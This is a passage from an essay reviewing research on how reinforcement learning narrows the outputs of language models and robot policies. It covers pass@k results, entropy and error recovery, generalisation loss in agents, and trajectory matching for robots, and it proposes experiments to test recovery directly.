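Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the kinds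 of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions within its existing range and often shrink that range.

Given hundreds of attempts, a base model may sometimes guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and by this measure reinforcement learning helped at every k. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. For each model, Yue and colleagues read the answers to 25 problems it rarely solved, and found correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. They also saw the pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

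In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests hardly changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model was therefore losing solutions after its pass@1 had levelled off, as the convergence account would predict.

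They attribute this to training on problems that the model can already solve. A problem with a success rate of one in eight has a pass@256 of practically 100%, so more practice on it can't raise that figure, but it still concentrates the model on its favourite solutions. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. (GRPO would learn nothing from these groups. Their method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from it.)

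Chen and colleagues also found that during training the model began to solve some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these gains may be luck, since a base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Most groups of answers to such a problem contain no correct answer, so training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples the right approach.

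The range doesn't always shrink. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current training mostly preserves the base model's range without expanding it, but notes that other researchers have reported substantial expansion in areas where base models had less training.

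The objective matters as well. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only pass@1. Maximising the logarithm of the success rate instead follows a weighted sum of the gradients for every k:

$$\nabla\ln p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Since ∇ln p equals ∇p/p, where p is the success rate, a problem with a success rate of 1% gets 90 times the weight of one with a success rate of 90%. The search method can also make a difference. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which learn from many randomly altered copies of the model. After training on easy maths problems, GRPO models fell below their base models on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised both measures above the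 base models on average, although GRPO improved pass@1 more.

### Narrow output and brittleness

A drop in pass@k means that a model solves fewer problems when it starts from the usual prompt. It doesn't measure brittleness, which concerns how the model copes after something has gone wrong. For example, a model that always writes the same correct proof has no variety in its output, but it might still spot an error that someone inserted into the proof.

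Suppose a model solves problems in 50 steps, has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and never notices its mistakes. It gets 61% of answers right. Training could raise this to 78% by halving the rate of mistakes, or by teaching the model to correct half of them. The two resulting models would score the same on ordinary problems, but if someone inserted a wrong first step, the first model would always fail and the second would succeed about 39% of the time.

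Reinforcement learning could make a model better or worse at correcting its mistakes. A model that trains on its own answers also trains on the mistakes in them, and when it corrects a mistake and gets the right result, the update reinforces the correction. The update also reinforces the mistake, since GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. But as mistakes become rarer, so do examples of correcting them, and the model may then lose the ability, like the agents that stopped falling off the hill.

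Total entropy doesn't reveal which of these has happened. A model that chooses equally among four correct solutions has the same entropy as one that chooses equally among one correct solution and three wrong ones. Yu and colleagues separate the two cases with an exact formula:

$$H(Y)=H(R)+p\,H(Y\mid\text{right})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong})$$

Here Y is the whole answer, R is whether that answer is correct, and p is the success rate. Entropy can therefore fall either because the model makes fewer kinds of mistakes, which is harmless, or because it has lost correct solutions.

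They trained models of two sizes with six algorithms and found that accuracy did not follow entropy. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the larger model trained with it still answered 71.0% of problems correctly on a standard maths test, where the best result was 77.2%. The number of distinct correct methods shrank in every trained model they could assess. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

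Jin and colleagues tested whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. They added an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. Cui and colleagues' curve therefore describes training without an intervention to maintain entropy, and a model can do better than the curve suggests. The correlation between entropy and average score also varied by task, from −0.89 on a programming test to 0.63 on a test of following instructions.

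Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO, a model gave higher probabilities to both its right and its wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed. This overconfidence could plausibly affect recovery, because a model that rechecks its work only when its confidence is low could miss more errors.

### Tests on other problems and tasks

*EEPO* (2025) offers some evidence that narrowing can harm performance on unfamiliar problems. It used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on one set of maths problems. As entropy collapsed, accuracy kept rising on test problems from the same set but fell on problems from another competition, AMC 2023. The paper attributes this decline to overfitting. In its final comparison, the GRPO model still scored 30.3% on AMC 2023, against 20.0% for the base model, so it had lost only part of its earlier gain. The paper's method briefly trains a copy of the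 model to avoid the answers the model has just given, then draws the group's remaining answers from that copy. This raised the AMC 2023 score to 45.0%.

Language models that act as agents can lose more of their ability outside the training environment. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in others. Training on household tasks raised success at those tasks by 47 percentage points but cut success at online shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. Across two versions of the starting model, success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons.

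The second version had first learned from example runs of the household, shopping and science laboratory tasks. After the same household training, its success rate at shopping fell only from 38.3% to 30.5%. Its success rate on a box-pushing puzzle that the examples did not include fell from 14.1% to 9.8%, while the first version had improved slightly. Broad training beforehand can therefore protect skills that fine-tuning doesn't exercise, but mainly those the earlier training covered. This supports the idea that pretraining partly compensates for narrow fine-tuning data, and it fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning makes language models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does.

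Liu and colleagues also found that inserting small amounts of irrelevant text into the agent's observations during training consistently improved success in other environments. Having the model reason step by step also helped preserve its performance in those environments, even where it did not help in the training environment.

These tests use new problems or entirely different tasks, so they measure forgetting and transfer more than the effects of small perturbations. Planting a cue is closer to a perturbation test, as in the experiment where an irrelevant tag made a model search the web unnecessarily.

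### Robots with more than one way to succeed

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It typically learns by imitation first, and reinforcement learning then improves its success rate. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary reward maximisation with a method designed to preserve several solutions. The researchers used two models, π₀ and π₀.₅, and trained only the part that produces actions, which has about 300 million parameters. They froze the part that interprets images and language, so fine-tuning could not erase what it had learned in pretraining.

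Their method, *trajectory matching*, runs the robot eight times from the same starting position. It then sets a target probability for each run:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\beta \tilde R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \tilde R_j}}$$

R̃ is the run's reward after rescaling within the group, and β controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. Training moves the policy's relative probabilities for these runs toward the targets. In a smaller group of four, suppose two runs go left and earn 1, one goes right and earns 0.97, and one fails and earns 0. With β = 1, the targets are 33%, 33%, 31% and 3%. The run that goes right keeps a substantial share despite its slightly lower reward, whereas a policy that maximises expected reward should eventually always go left. The method can't preserve a solution that never appears in a group.

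In a simulated test called WallDetour, a robot can go around either side of a wall to reach a target, and the left route is shorter. After reward maximisation, 95% of successful runs went left, compared with 55% after trajectory matching. When Ma and colleagues blocked the left route, only the policy trained by trajectory matching reached the target. They saw the same pattern with a real robot that could place a block on either of two targets. When the nearer target was obstructed, the policy trained by reward maximisation failed, while the one trained by trajectory matching used the farther target.

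This is a clear case of narrowing that causes failure in a controllable state, since the other route remained open. But it doesn't necessarily show that the more varied policy was better at recovering. A policy that ignored the obstacle and picked a side at random would get past a blocked left route on 45% of attempts if it went left 55% of the time, and on 5% if it went left 95% of the time. Varied habits would help even if neither policy had learned to respond to a blocked route.

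In one of the larger tests, the models trained on 45 manipulation tasks and then attempted five new ones. In the other, they trained in three simulated scenes and then had to complete five instructions in a row in a fourth. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | Model | Imitation only | Reward maximisation | Trajectory matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | π₀ | 49.9 | 65.5 | 69.9 |
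| New tasks | π₀.₅ | 41.2 | 47.8 | 59.3 |
| New scene | π₀ | 57.5 | 55.3 | 61.9 |
| New scene | π₀.₅ | 61.3 | 79.1 | 82.1 |

Trajectory matching did best in all four comparisons. Reward maximisation, which narrows behaviour most, still beat imitation in three of them and was only slightly worse in the fourth, so it usually made these models better in unfamiliar conditions. The models apparently gained more from what they learned about handling objects than they lost by dropping alternative strategies, except where the test removed the one strategy they had kept.

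### Experiments that would test recovery directly

A version of relay evaluation could test whether fine-tuning makes a language model worse at recovering from errors. Researchers would take half-finished solutions, some correct and some with one inserted error, and have copies of the model from before, during and after reinforcement learning complete them. They would need to confirm that some other model can still reach the right answer from each starting point. They would also need to compare each copy's success with and without the error, because a copy that is better at math will correctly finish more solutions of both kinds.

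Chen and colleagues' models from the fifth and the last pass would be useful to compare, because they differed in pass@256 but hardly in pass@1. If the later model were clearly worse at correcting inserted errors, a difference in skill on ordinary problems could not easily explain it. Comparing runs with and without Jin and colleagues' entropy bonus would show whether keeping entropy up prevents the decline. For agents that use tools, the equivalent of an inserted error is a failed search or a false result in a task the agent can still complete another way.

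For robots, the test would be to nudge the arm or move the object partway through a run while leaving the preferred route open. A policy with several routes would then have no automatic advantage over a policy with one, since both would have to correct the same disturbance. Repeating the test on copies of the policy saved throughout training would show whether it recovers less well as it settles on one route.
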